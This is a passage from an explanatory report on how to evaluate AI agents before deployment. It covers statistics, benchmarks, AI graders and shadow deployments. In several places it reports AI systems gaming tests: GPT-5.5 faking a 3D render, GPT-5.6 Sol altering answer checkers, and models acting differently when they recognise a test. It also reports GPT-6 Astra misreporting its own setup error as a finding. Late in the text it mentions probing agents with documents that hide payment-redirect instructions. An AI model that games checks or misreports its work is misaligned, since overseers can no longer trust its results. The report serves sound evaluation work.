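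These differences are large, and the department reads the research it cites as evidence that current vehicles outperform the average human driver, though it notes that the findings are specific to one operator. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly remains unconvinced that results from American cities will carry over to London's complex road network. Its doubt is not evidence that the vehicles would do badly in London, where both the streets and the human drivers are different. Settling the question would take data comparing the vehicles with careful local drivers on the same London roads.

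### Lower confidence bounds and non-inferiority margins

Suppose that an agent processes 200 invoices and gets 190 right. Its score is 95%, but it might have scored 93% or 97% on a different 200. The lower confidence bound is the lowest success rate still reasonably compatible with the results observed. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is the value of *p* for which

P(190 or more correct out of 200, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05.

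The lower bound on the agent's true success rate is about 91.7%. An agent with that true rate would score 95% or higher in only one test out of twenty, and a worse agent would do so even less often. If the company requires 94%, this agent's 95% score does not yet show that it qualifies. In a larger test, with 1,900 correct out of 2,000, the score would still be 95%, but the lower bound would rise to about 94.1%, which meets the requirement.

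The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If all 200 invoices came from four suppliers, an agent that misread one supplier's layout might fail on all of that supplier's invoices, and the test would contain much less information than 200 independent cases. *READY or Not*, Scale AI's proposal for qualifying agents, therefore groups cases from the same patient, customer or site when calculating the bound. It also does not count repeated runs of one case as new cases.

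A bound on the agent's own score is enough when the company has a fixed target. To compare the agent with people, the company must also set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against the human baseline that it will accept. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may want a drug that is slightly less effective than the standard one if it is cheaper or easier to take. Likewise, a company might accept an agent that is one point less accurate than its clerks but pays suppliers the same day.

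To apply the margin, the company estimates the difference between the agent and the clerks and then finds the lower confidence bound of that difference. Suppose that clerks got 188 out of a separate 200 invoices right, or 94%. The agent is one percentage point ahead, but both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between tests, is

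√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.0228,

or 2.28 points. The lower bound is approximately 1 − 1.645 × 2.28, which is −2.75 points. The results are therefore compatible with an agent that is up to 2.75 points worse than the clerks. The agent passes if the company allowed a shortfall of three points and fails if it allowed two. A company that accepts only improvements would require the lower bound to be above zero, and one that wants a safety margin would require it to be above some positive number.

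Giving the agent and the clerks the same invoices usually narrows the uncertainty, because neither can get an easier set by chance. The company should also choose the margin before it sees the results, since otherwise it can always find one that the agent passes. It should keep comparing new agents with the original human baseline. If each agent could be three points worse than the one before it, performance could fall nine points over three replacements without any agent failing the test.

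### The agent together with its reviewers

Many organisations have people review some of an agent's work. Suppliers and patients experience the combined result, so the standard should apply to the agent together with its reviewers. *READY or Not* calculates this as

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases that the organisation accepts without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *h* is the success rate among reviewed cases.

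Suppose the company accepts 70% of the agent's invoices without review, and 95% of those are right. If 98% of the reviewed invoices come out right, overall reliability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.959, or about 96%. If only 85% of them do, it is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92, or 92%. With the same agent but weaker reviewers, the company makes about twice as many mistakes and no longer meets a 95% reliability requirement.

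Reviewers who get 85% right may still be useful, even though the agent gets 95% right on the invoices that skip review, because reviewers receive the cases the agent is least sure of. If the agent alone would have got 60% of those right, removing the reviewers would reduce overall reliability from 92% to 84.5%. Because reviewers get these harder cases, the company has to estimate *h* on the invoices they will receive rather than on ordinary ones, with the agent's answer in front of them if that is how they will work. Staged rollouts can help answer the separate question of whether reviewers catch the agent's errors.

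### Choosing a review rule and then testing it

The company also needs a rule for which cases to review. In the simplest version, the agent states how confident it is in each answer, and a person reviews every answer whose confidence is below some threshold. A higher threshold means more review and usually fewer mistakes.

*READY or Not* chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. If a company tries dozens of thresholds on the same 375 cases, the one that scores best will do so partly because it happens to suit those cases. The company should therefore settle on a threshold and then test it on fresh cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on the fresh cases meets the target. If it fails, the company must test any new threshold on another unused set.

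The researchers tried this procedure on 16 agents and 750 clinical-audit cases, split randomly into two sets of 375. In each case, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that data was missing or the case was medically ambiguous.

On the first half, GPT-5.4 working alone got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the target of 76% for agent and reviewers together on the second half, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital with 1,000 audits a month would have to review 96 more of them with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

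Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 assigned higher confidence to the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% expected by chance (counting ties as half). The formula gives a success rate of about 84% for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4 on the unreviewed cases in the second half. Sonnet 5's arrangement had a higher estimated overall reliability, 85.6% against 82.8%, even though fewer of its cases were reviewed.

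Another agent, GLM-5.2, needed only 10.9% review and reached an estimated 76.2% on the second half, just above the target, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. The researchers had tried to avoid such failures by aiming five points above the target when they chose each threshold. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the resulting rules qualified with this allowance and only 46% without it.

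The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the reviewed cases right but didn't measure their accuracy, which is an important gap. They calculated that the arrangement would fail if reviewers' accuracy fell below 67.7% with Sonnet 5 or 80.5% with GPT-5.4. A hospital could check its own reviewers against those figures.

Meeting the 76% target also doesn't show that the agent and its reviewers are as good as people doing the whole job. If people really would get 90% right on any case sent to them, having them review every case would be 90% reliable. The target accepts considerably more mistakes in return for less work, which may be sensible for a retrospective audit.

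### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aviation researchers tried to show that flying a large passenger aircraft with one pilot on duty during cruise would be as safe as flying it with two, and could not. European rules require at least two pilots on these aircraft. Manufacturers proposed letting one fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, with extra automation taking over some of the sleeping pilot's duties. The automation was not necessarily an AI agent. The new arrangement had to be as safe as the best one already available, which was two pilots working with modern automation.

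The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study that drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA was slightly more guarded in its own summary, writing that, within the limits of the research, equivalence to current cockpits "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The study did not prove that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous.

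Much of the problem was that the second pilot does things no existing system does as well. Pilots check each other's decisions, and the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for this. In one simulator scenario, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision. A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation study, and can ask questions if something seems odd. Sensors were not yet accurate enough to match this. Waking the other pilot doesn't help immediately, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

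Other gaps came from missing information. Manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that would help pilots brief each other before and after a rest, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. A manufacturer could fairly object that the study had judged an unfinished product, but the missing details did not cast doubt on the safety of the existing arrangement. The party proposing a change is also usually best placed to supply the missing evidence.

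Waiting for that evidence also meant giving up relatively little. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from the change unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours, while a mistake could destroy an airliner. Wrongly adopting the new arrangement would have been far worse than wrongly keeping the old one, so by the earlier calculation even a small probability of inferior safety was enough to justify refusal. A hospital with nobody to read its scans would lose more by waiting.

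EASA now plans to focus on introducing the new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights. It will consider allowing flights with fewer pilots only if data from those two-pilot flights shows that the technology improves safety, so manufacturers can gather the evidence while a second pilot is still there to catch mistakes.

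## Benchmarks run before deployment

A pre-deployment benchmark is usually the first evidence an organisation has about an agent. A company can build its own from old invoices, but the best-known benchmarks come from AI developers and research groups, which test many models on work from many jobs. Three of these use real office or freelance work instead of exam questions, and the same models perform very differently across them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched experienced professionals on one, but on another it completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard a client would accept. Most of the difference comes from how each benchmark selects and scores its tasks.

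### Building and scoring a benchmark

The builder of a work benchmark samples tasks from a job, writes a brief for each, collects a person's finished work for comparison, grades the agent's work and combines the grades into a score. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a well-documented example.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

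A brief consists of a request and, often, reference files. For the clerk's post, a request might be to list the invoices that a firm should pay this week, with the invoices, purchase orders and delivery records attached. GDPval briefs went through five human reviews on average, and the writers revised them after each round. A professional also produced the "deliverable" for each one, such as a spreadsheet, report or set of slides. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

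Another professional from the same occupation compares the agent's deliverable with the person's, without labels, and decides which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Graders can still sometimes tell which deliverable is the agent's, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude often wrote in the first person. Two graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time, so any score depends partly on who did the grading.

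The score also depends on how the builder combines the grades. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% scores 30% if only wins count, or 50% if ties count too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both kinds of figure.

GDPval's average over 44 occupations can also hide a weakness in the one an employer cares about. Its public part has 220 tasks, or five per occupation. An agent that succeeds at only 55% of the tasks in an occupation would still get all five right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

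### Three benchmarks and their scores

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model on GDPval in the 2025 tests. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity soon afterwards and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still.

Now that people are no longer clearly ahead, newer tests tend to rank models against each other. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reruns the 220 public tasks as GDPval-AA and gives each model an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 still rated higher on GDPval-AA than the newer Claude Fable 5.2. An Elo rating helps an employer choose between two agents, but it does not show how either compares with the employer's staff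 unless people are rated on the same scale.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects, nearly all of which a client had already paid for. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised the mean to 28.9 hours.

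Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

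The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, but on only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for all 240. By the autumn Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the index with the Center. The best score almost doubled to 41.3% in November 2026, with the release of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

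Better models account for only part of this rise. In the 2025 tests, an agent could spend at most $30 on each project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. A company that buys the same model without this setup should expect worse results.

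In its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests agents on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two in its title, none of which met the employee standard.

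| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | Regular tasks at one research organisation |
| Standard | As good as a professional's deliverable | Acceptable to a reasonable client | Acceptable to the employer |
| What the score counts | Comparisons won, or won and tied | Projects completed acceptably | Requirements met |
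| Early best score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 65% (October 2026) |
| Later result | Parity with professionals (GPT-5.2) | 41.3% (November 2026) | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

### Why the same models look so different

In autumn 2026, Fable 5.1 met 65% of Epoch's requirements but completed only 17.92% of the freelance projects. It scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software engineering test that Scale Labs also runs. The benchmarks measure different things, so these results are consistent.

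The scoring rule alone can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose an agent writes ten reports and each one meets 65% of the requirements. Its rubric score is 65%, but if a client accepts only reports that meet every requirement, its acceptance rate is zero. If graders instead compare each report with one by a colleague who also makes mistakes, the agent might win half the time. A rubric score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the agent can do about two-thirds of the job.

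The missing 35% can also be the part that matters most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The experiment's main conclusion came from a setup mistake, so meeting most of the other requirements could not make it valid.

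Changing the scoring method can reverse the ranking of two agents on the same test. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric. When a judge compares whole deliverables, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, with an Elo rating of 1800 to 1785. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means the judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work only about 52% of the time.

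The benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that when early agents failed a project, the work was of amateurish quality in 45.6% of cases and incomplete in 35.7%, with some projects in both groups. The same agents succeeded at some writing, data retrieval, image and audio projects.

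The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the freelance projects did not fall as the time a person needed went up. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at short jobs such as transcribing music. An employer can therefore predict an agent's success better from the kind of work than from its length.

Employers choosing between published benchmarks should look for the one whose tasks and standard are closest to the role, even if it is less well known. For most roles no such benchmark exists. Employers should then copy Epoch's approach, because they already know what they would accept from their own staff. However, if a tester keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the score will understate how much of the job agents could take over. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could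 usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work.

### Using AI to grade AI

Human grading is slow and expensive, so benchmark builders have tried to replace human graders with AI models. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That seems close enough to be useful, but the Remote Labor Index shows how an automated grader can go wrong as agents improve.

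The Center for AI Safety built a grader that opened each deliverable in a real application and judged whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the grader's threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, matching the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed. The grader then overstated the success of two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that they passed.

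In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would normally produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A grader could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, a kind of computer use that the agents themselves are bad at.

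The automated grader still put the models in nearly the right order. A company could therefore use such a grader to decide which agents to examine further, but should not rely on it to decide whether an agent has reached a fixed standard. The company would also need people to check a fresh sample of grades whenever it changed the model.

Human graders need checking as well. When almost all the work is bad, they can agree most of the time without any skill. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 71% for GDPval, but two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree in about 95% of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about borderline work, which is more common now that agents are better.

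### Work that arrives ready to do

A benchmark task usually contains everything the agent needs to complete it, but at work, finding out what the task is can take much of the effort. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in GDPval, and the model they tested did worse when they removed some of the context from the requests. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, tutoring and any other project that requires direct contact with the client.

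Making a benchmark fair also removes difficulties that a worker would face. When a freelance project lacked a file or had an unclear brief, Mazeika and colleagues had to ask the freelancer for the missing material or drop the project, because nobody can fairly grade an answer to an impossible brief. But an accounts clerk who receives an invoice without a delivery record has to notice the gap and call the warehouse, and a benchmark whose gaps have already been filled doesn't test whether an agent would do the same.

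Some newer benchmarks test how an agent handles missing information. HiL-Bench, on the Scale Labs site, measures whether the agent recognises the gap and asks a useful question about it. The best agent listed there in autumn 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.67, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32. An employer can run a similar test by deleting one document from some of its test cases and giving the agent a way to ask for it.

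Exceptions need the same deliberate attention, because a random sample of work contains few of them. If one invoice in 200 is a duplicate, a test of 300 random invoices has a 22% chance of containing none (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The company should therefore add extra duplicates and report the results for them separately, because an overall score doesn't show how often the agent pays them by mistake. If an agent handles 98% of ordinary invoices correctly but pays half of all duplicates, it scores 88.4% on a test where duplicates make up a fifth of the cases, and 97.8% in ordinary work, where they are one in 200.

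### Leaked test material

A benchmark score overstates an agent's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Benchmark tasks and their answers can end up on the internet and then in training data. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying it, which Hong and colleagues compare to preparing a pupil for one particular exam. The model then does well on the benchmark without becoming equally good at the skills the benchmark is meant to measure.

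Suppose an agent can do 70% of the tasks in a test on its own but has seen the answers to a fifth of them. If it gets all of those right, its score rises to 76% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7). Someone looking only at the score could mistake the extra six points for greater ability.

The main way to protect a benchmark is to keep its contents secret. Mazeika and colleagues published ten of their projects and kept 230 private, and they block agents from visiting websites where some of the human deliverables appear. Scale Labs lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the test's prompts, because a developer that has seen them could prepare for the next round. By contrast, anyone can download GDPval's 220 public tasks, which GDPval-AA also uses.

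An agent is less likely to have seen a company's old invoices than most published tests, but it may still find the answers if it can look up the clerk's decisions in the accounts system during the test. The company should remove those records from the test environment. It can also write a few new cases, or change the names, dates and amounts in the old ones, and see whether the agent's score drops.

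### One success is not consistency

An agent that completes a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow, because language models usually produce their output partly at random. Researchers measure consistency with pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

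An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

Developers often report a similarly named measure, pass@*k*, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, it is almost 100% with eight attempts. It suits work in which somebody can compare the attempts and keep the best, such as drafting a slogan. It is no use for paying suppliers, because a firm can't send eight payments and keep the correct one.

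To estimate pass^*k*, the tester runs each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs and 36 of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.8. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

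Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of handling any invoice correctly, whoever the supplier is, while another always succeeds with nine suppliers and always fails with the tenth. Both get 90% of invoices right, but pass^8, the average chance of handling the same invoice correctly eight times in a row, is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent is much easier to deploy because the company can give the tenth supplier's invoices to a clerk, whereas it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

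Agents can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they recognise their own mistakes, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in the clinical-audit trial in *READY or Not*. A single accuracy score does not show either difference.

How much consistency a role requires depends on what happens after a failure. Epoch could start using an agent for charts when it got them right most of the time, because a person who sees a bad chart can ask for another. An employer giving a clerk's role to an agent can tolerate fewer failures, since it may discover a wrong payment only when a supplier complains.

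### Cheating and behaving differently in a test

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, as GPT-5.5 did with its bathroom picture. In software work, an agent might change the program that checks its answer so that the program accepts a wrong one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

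Cheating makes an agent's test score hard to interpret. An agent that passes 90% of its tests but cheats in a third of those passes has done only 60% of the work honestly. It may cheat more or less often in another job, depending on how easy cheating is there and whether anyone would notice. Testers tend to study the failures because they expect to find problems there, but they should also read the records of some successful runs to see how the agent got its result.

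Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so an agent that behaves well in a benchmark may behave differently in the job.

### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these problems, a benchmark is a quick way to reject an unfit agent. Suppose a company needs an agent to get 95% of invoices right, and tests one on 20 old invoices. If the agent gets only 15 right, the company can reject it with some confidence, because an agent that met the requirement would score that low in only about one in 400 such tests. But if the agent gets all 20 right, the lower confidence bound on its success rate is still only 86%, so the company would need to test many more invoices to confirm that it meets the requirement.

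Because benchmarks simplify the work, an agent's failure on one counts for more than a success. An agent that can't match an invoice to a purchase order when given both is unlikely to manage when it has to find them first.

A company can reject a good agent by mistake if it tests the wrong work or sets the agent up badly. Trouble with 3D models is a poor reason to turn down an agent that will only process invoices. Setup faults are harder to spot. In OpenAI's tests, more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the squares with a prompt that, among other things, told the model to check its files. The same prompt raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. Before rejecting an agent, the tester should look at what went wrong, see whether a simple change fixes it, and test the changed version on new cases.

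Benchmarks also let a company test cases that it could not responsibly try in live work. A tester can give the agent a forged invoice, an email asking for a change of bank details an hour before payment, or a document with hidden instructions to send money elsewhere. The agent works in a copy of the payment system, so nobody loses anything if it is fooled. The tester can then change the wording and try again a hundred times. In live work, the company might wait years for a good forgery and learn of it only after the money was gone.

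## Shadow deployments

A shadow deployment gives the agent the work that actually arrives, rather than cases chosen for a benchmark, while a person continues to do the job.

### How the procedure works

In an accounts department, software copies each invoice and its attachments to the agent when the clerk receives them, and the agent has the same access to company records as the clerk. The agent decides whether to pay the invoice, hold it or ask a question about it. The system stores that decision but blocks any payment or email. The clerk can't see the agent's decision and handles the invoice as usual. Later, the company compares the two sets of decisions and asks another person to judge the cases where they differ.

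The agent has to see each invoice when the clerk does, because a day later the accounts system may already show what the clerk did, or the supplier may have corrected the amount. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy in steps, recommends saving each prediction when the software makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs. It also recommends recording who made any later correction, since not every edit should be treated as correct.

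Blocking the agent's actions leaves part of the job untested, because nobody finds out whether the agent can operate the payment system. GitHub covers this with a separate test, in which the software makes its changes to a harmless copy of the live system. (Confusingly, it calls this "shadow evaluation".)

### What live work reveals

In a shadow deployment, the agent sees each kind of case as often as it occurs in the job. If a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and one in 200 is a duplicate, a month in shadow gives the agent about 50 real duplicates. The invoices also have the faults found in practice, such as a scan with the total cut off or an attachment meant for another customer.

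The length of the trial determines which conditions it covers. A trial from May to July would miss the year-end rush. Work also changes from one year to the next. *Validation is not enough* argues that tests on past records show how well a medical AI system performs under conditions like those in the records, but hospital conditions rarely stay the same. Doctors change how they treat patients and write notes, and hospitals change their software.

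Medical researchers call a shadow deployment a "silent trial". According to *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the lack of evidence about how AI tools perform in the places that will use them is a major gap in knowledge. A recent trial in Boston shows why local evidence matters. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that reads cancer patients' notes and identifies six side effects of immunotherapy. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real cases or raises false alarms.

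On 263 past notes that experts had labelled, the system scored 0.92 for side effects the patient currently had. The researchers then ran it silently for three months on 884 new notes, and the score fell to 0.72. For past side effects, it fell from 0.91 to 0.79. Running the system cost about two US cents a note.

Gallifant and colleagues think the drop probably came from changes in the notes. They had developed the system on a small, curated collection, and the new notes used different templates and covered a wider range of patients and writing styles. The trial can't show how much each change contributed. It also took place within the same health system as the earlier tests, so the drop might be larger at a hospital elsewhere.

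It is hard to say how often silent trials find a drop like this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers use different terms, report different things and seldom check the AI's outputs against the patient's true condition. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a 2026 statement from Adelaide University, which led the review, attributes these problems to a lack of clear guidelines. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, covers silent trials together with other studies of medical AI after development. It maps the evidence instead of calculating an average effect, because the studies differ so much in design.

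### Why agreement is not accuracy

How often the agent agreed with the person is the easiest result to report from a shadow deployment, but it is a poor measure of how often the agent was right.

Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether to pay an invoice, and gets 900 of them right. Agent A is right 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the clerk's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

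0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868, or 86.8%.

Agent B learned from the clerk's past decisions and repeats all 100 of the clerk's mistakes. It also makes 132 mistakes on invoices the clerk got right. It agrees with the clerk on 868 invoices, as often as Agent A does, but is right on only 768.

| Out of 1,000 invoices | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and clerk both right | 864 | 768 |
| Only the clerk right | 36 | 132 |
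| Only the agent right | 96 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 100 |
| **Agent agrees with the clerk** | **868** | **868** |
| **Agent is right** | **960** | **768** |

A company that looked only at agreement could not tell the better agent from the worse one. Raising the required agreement to 95% would make things worse, because it would rule out a perfect agent, which would agree with this clerk only 90% of the time. Any agent that met the requirement would have to repeat at least half of the clerk's mistakes.

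### Adjudicating the disagreements

The company can tell the two agents apart by checking who was right in the 132 disagreements. Agent A was right in 96 and the clerk in 36, so Agent A got 60 more invoices right than the clerk, a lead of 6 percentage points. Agent B was right in none and is 13.2 points behind the clerk.

The disagreements are enough to compare the agent with the clerk, because any invoice on which they agree counts equally for both. To measure how accurate either one is, the company also has to check a random sample of the invoices on which they agreed. In a sample of 100, it would expect to find about 12 shared mistakes with Agent B and usually none with Agent A.

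The adjudicator should not know which decision came from the agent. A colleague of the clerk may favour the clerk, especially if jobs depend on the result, and the agent's supplier has the opposite interest, so someone outside both groups is a better choice. Putting the two decisions into the same format and shuffling their order also helps, since an agent's writing can reveal which decision it made.

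Ideally, the adjudicator works out an answer before seeing either decision, because a suggested answer is hard to ignore. Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 clinical research staff to label 20 notes, sometimes with the system's suggestions and sometimes without. They measured how much the staff agreed with each other on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the severity of current side effects, the suggestions raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other.

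Accuracy improved much less. The share of reviews with all six severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. The suggestions also reduced the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. But the researchers warn that people may have anchored on the suggestions and accepted some of the system's errors. If reviewers like these had judged the system after seeing its answers, their near-unanimous verdicts could have made it look far more accurate than it was.

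The adjudicator must also be able to accept both decisions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that an agent can give different but equally acceptable responses to the same request. If the clerk phones a supplier about a wrong amount and the agent would have emailed, the company shouldn't count the difference as a mistake.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Later events settle some disagreements between the agent and the person without an adjudicator. If the clerk paid an invoice that the agent would have held as a duplicate, the supplier's next statement may show that the company paid twice. Such an outcome is better evidence than an expert's opinion, but it usually exists only for the option the person chose.

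If the clerk held an invoice that the agent would have paid, no money left the company, so nobody sees whether it would have gone to a fraudster. The company therefore learns more from outcomes about invoices the agent would have wrongly held than about those it would have wrongly paid, and wrong payments are likely to be the more expensive mistakes.

Even an outcome that appears in every record may depend on what the person in the role decided. *The silent trial* describes testing an AI tool that identified obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, from ultrasound images. The researchers counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery. They acknowledge that surgery also depends on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily, a tool that had correctly found no blockage would be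 counted as wrong.

A company can recover some of the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of the invoices the clerk held. When the final outcome takes too long to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier result that correlates with it. It also recommends "off-policy evaluation", which uses the cases one decision-maker handled to estimate how another would have done.

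Off-policy evaluation uses the cases in which the person happened to do what the agent would have done, and gives each a weight of

1 / (the probability that the person made that choice).

Suppose clerks hold one in five invoices of a certain kind and the agent would hold them all. Each invoice the clerks held then counts five times, so that the held invoices represent the whole group. The method can't produce an estimate if the clerks never held any invoices of that kind, and it can mislead if they chose which ones to hold for reasons missing from the records, such as something a supplier told them on the phone.

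### After the first different action

In work with several steps, a shadow deployment can leave the company unable to observe the agent's later decisions as well as the final outcome. Suppose an invoice arrives without a delivery record. The clerk calls the warehouse, learns that half the order is missing and pays half the amount. The agent would have emailed the supplier, but that email was never sent, so there is no reply to show the agent and nobody can tell what it would have done next. The company could give the agent the warehouse's answer and let it continue, but that would test the agent with information it had not asked for.

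The more steps a case has, the more likely the agent is to depart from the person's recorded actions, after which the record stops being useful. An agent that chooses the same action as the person at 90% of steps, independently each time, would match the person throughout a ten-step case only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Roles made up of single decisions, such as sorting scans into normal and abnormal, largely avoid this problem.

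Researchers on self-driving cars have measured how much it matters whether a system is actually driving when it is tested. An "open-loop" evaluation compares the route a system plans with the route a human driver took in a recording. In a "closed-loop" evaluation, the system drives in a simulator, where its steering determines what it sees next and other vehicles can react to it. In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving models with the same error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove.

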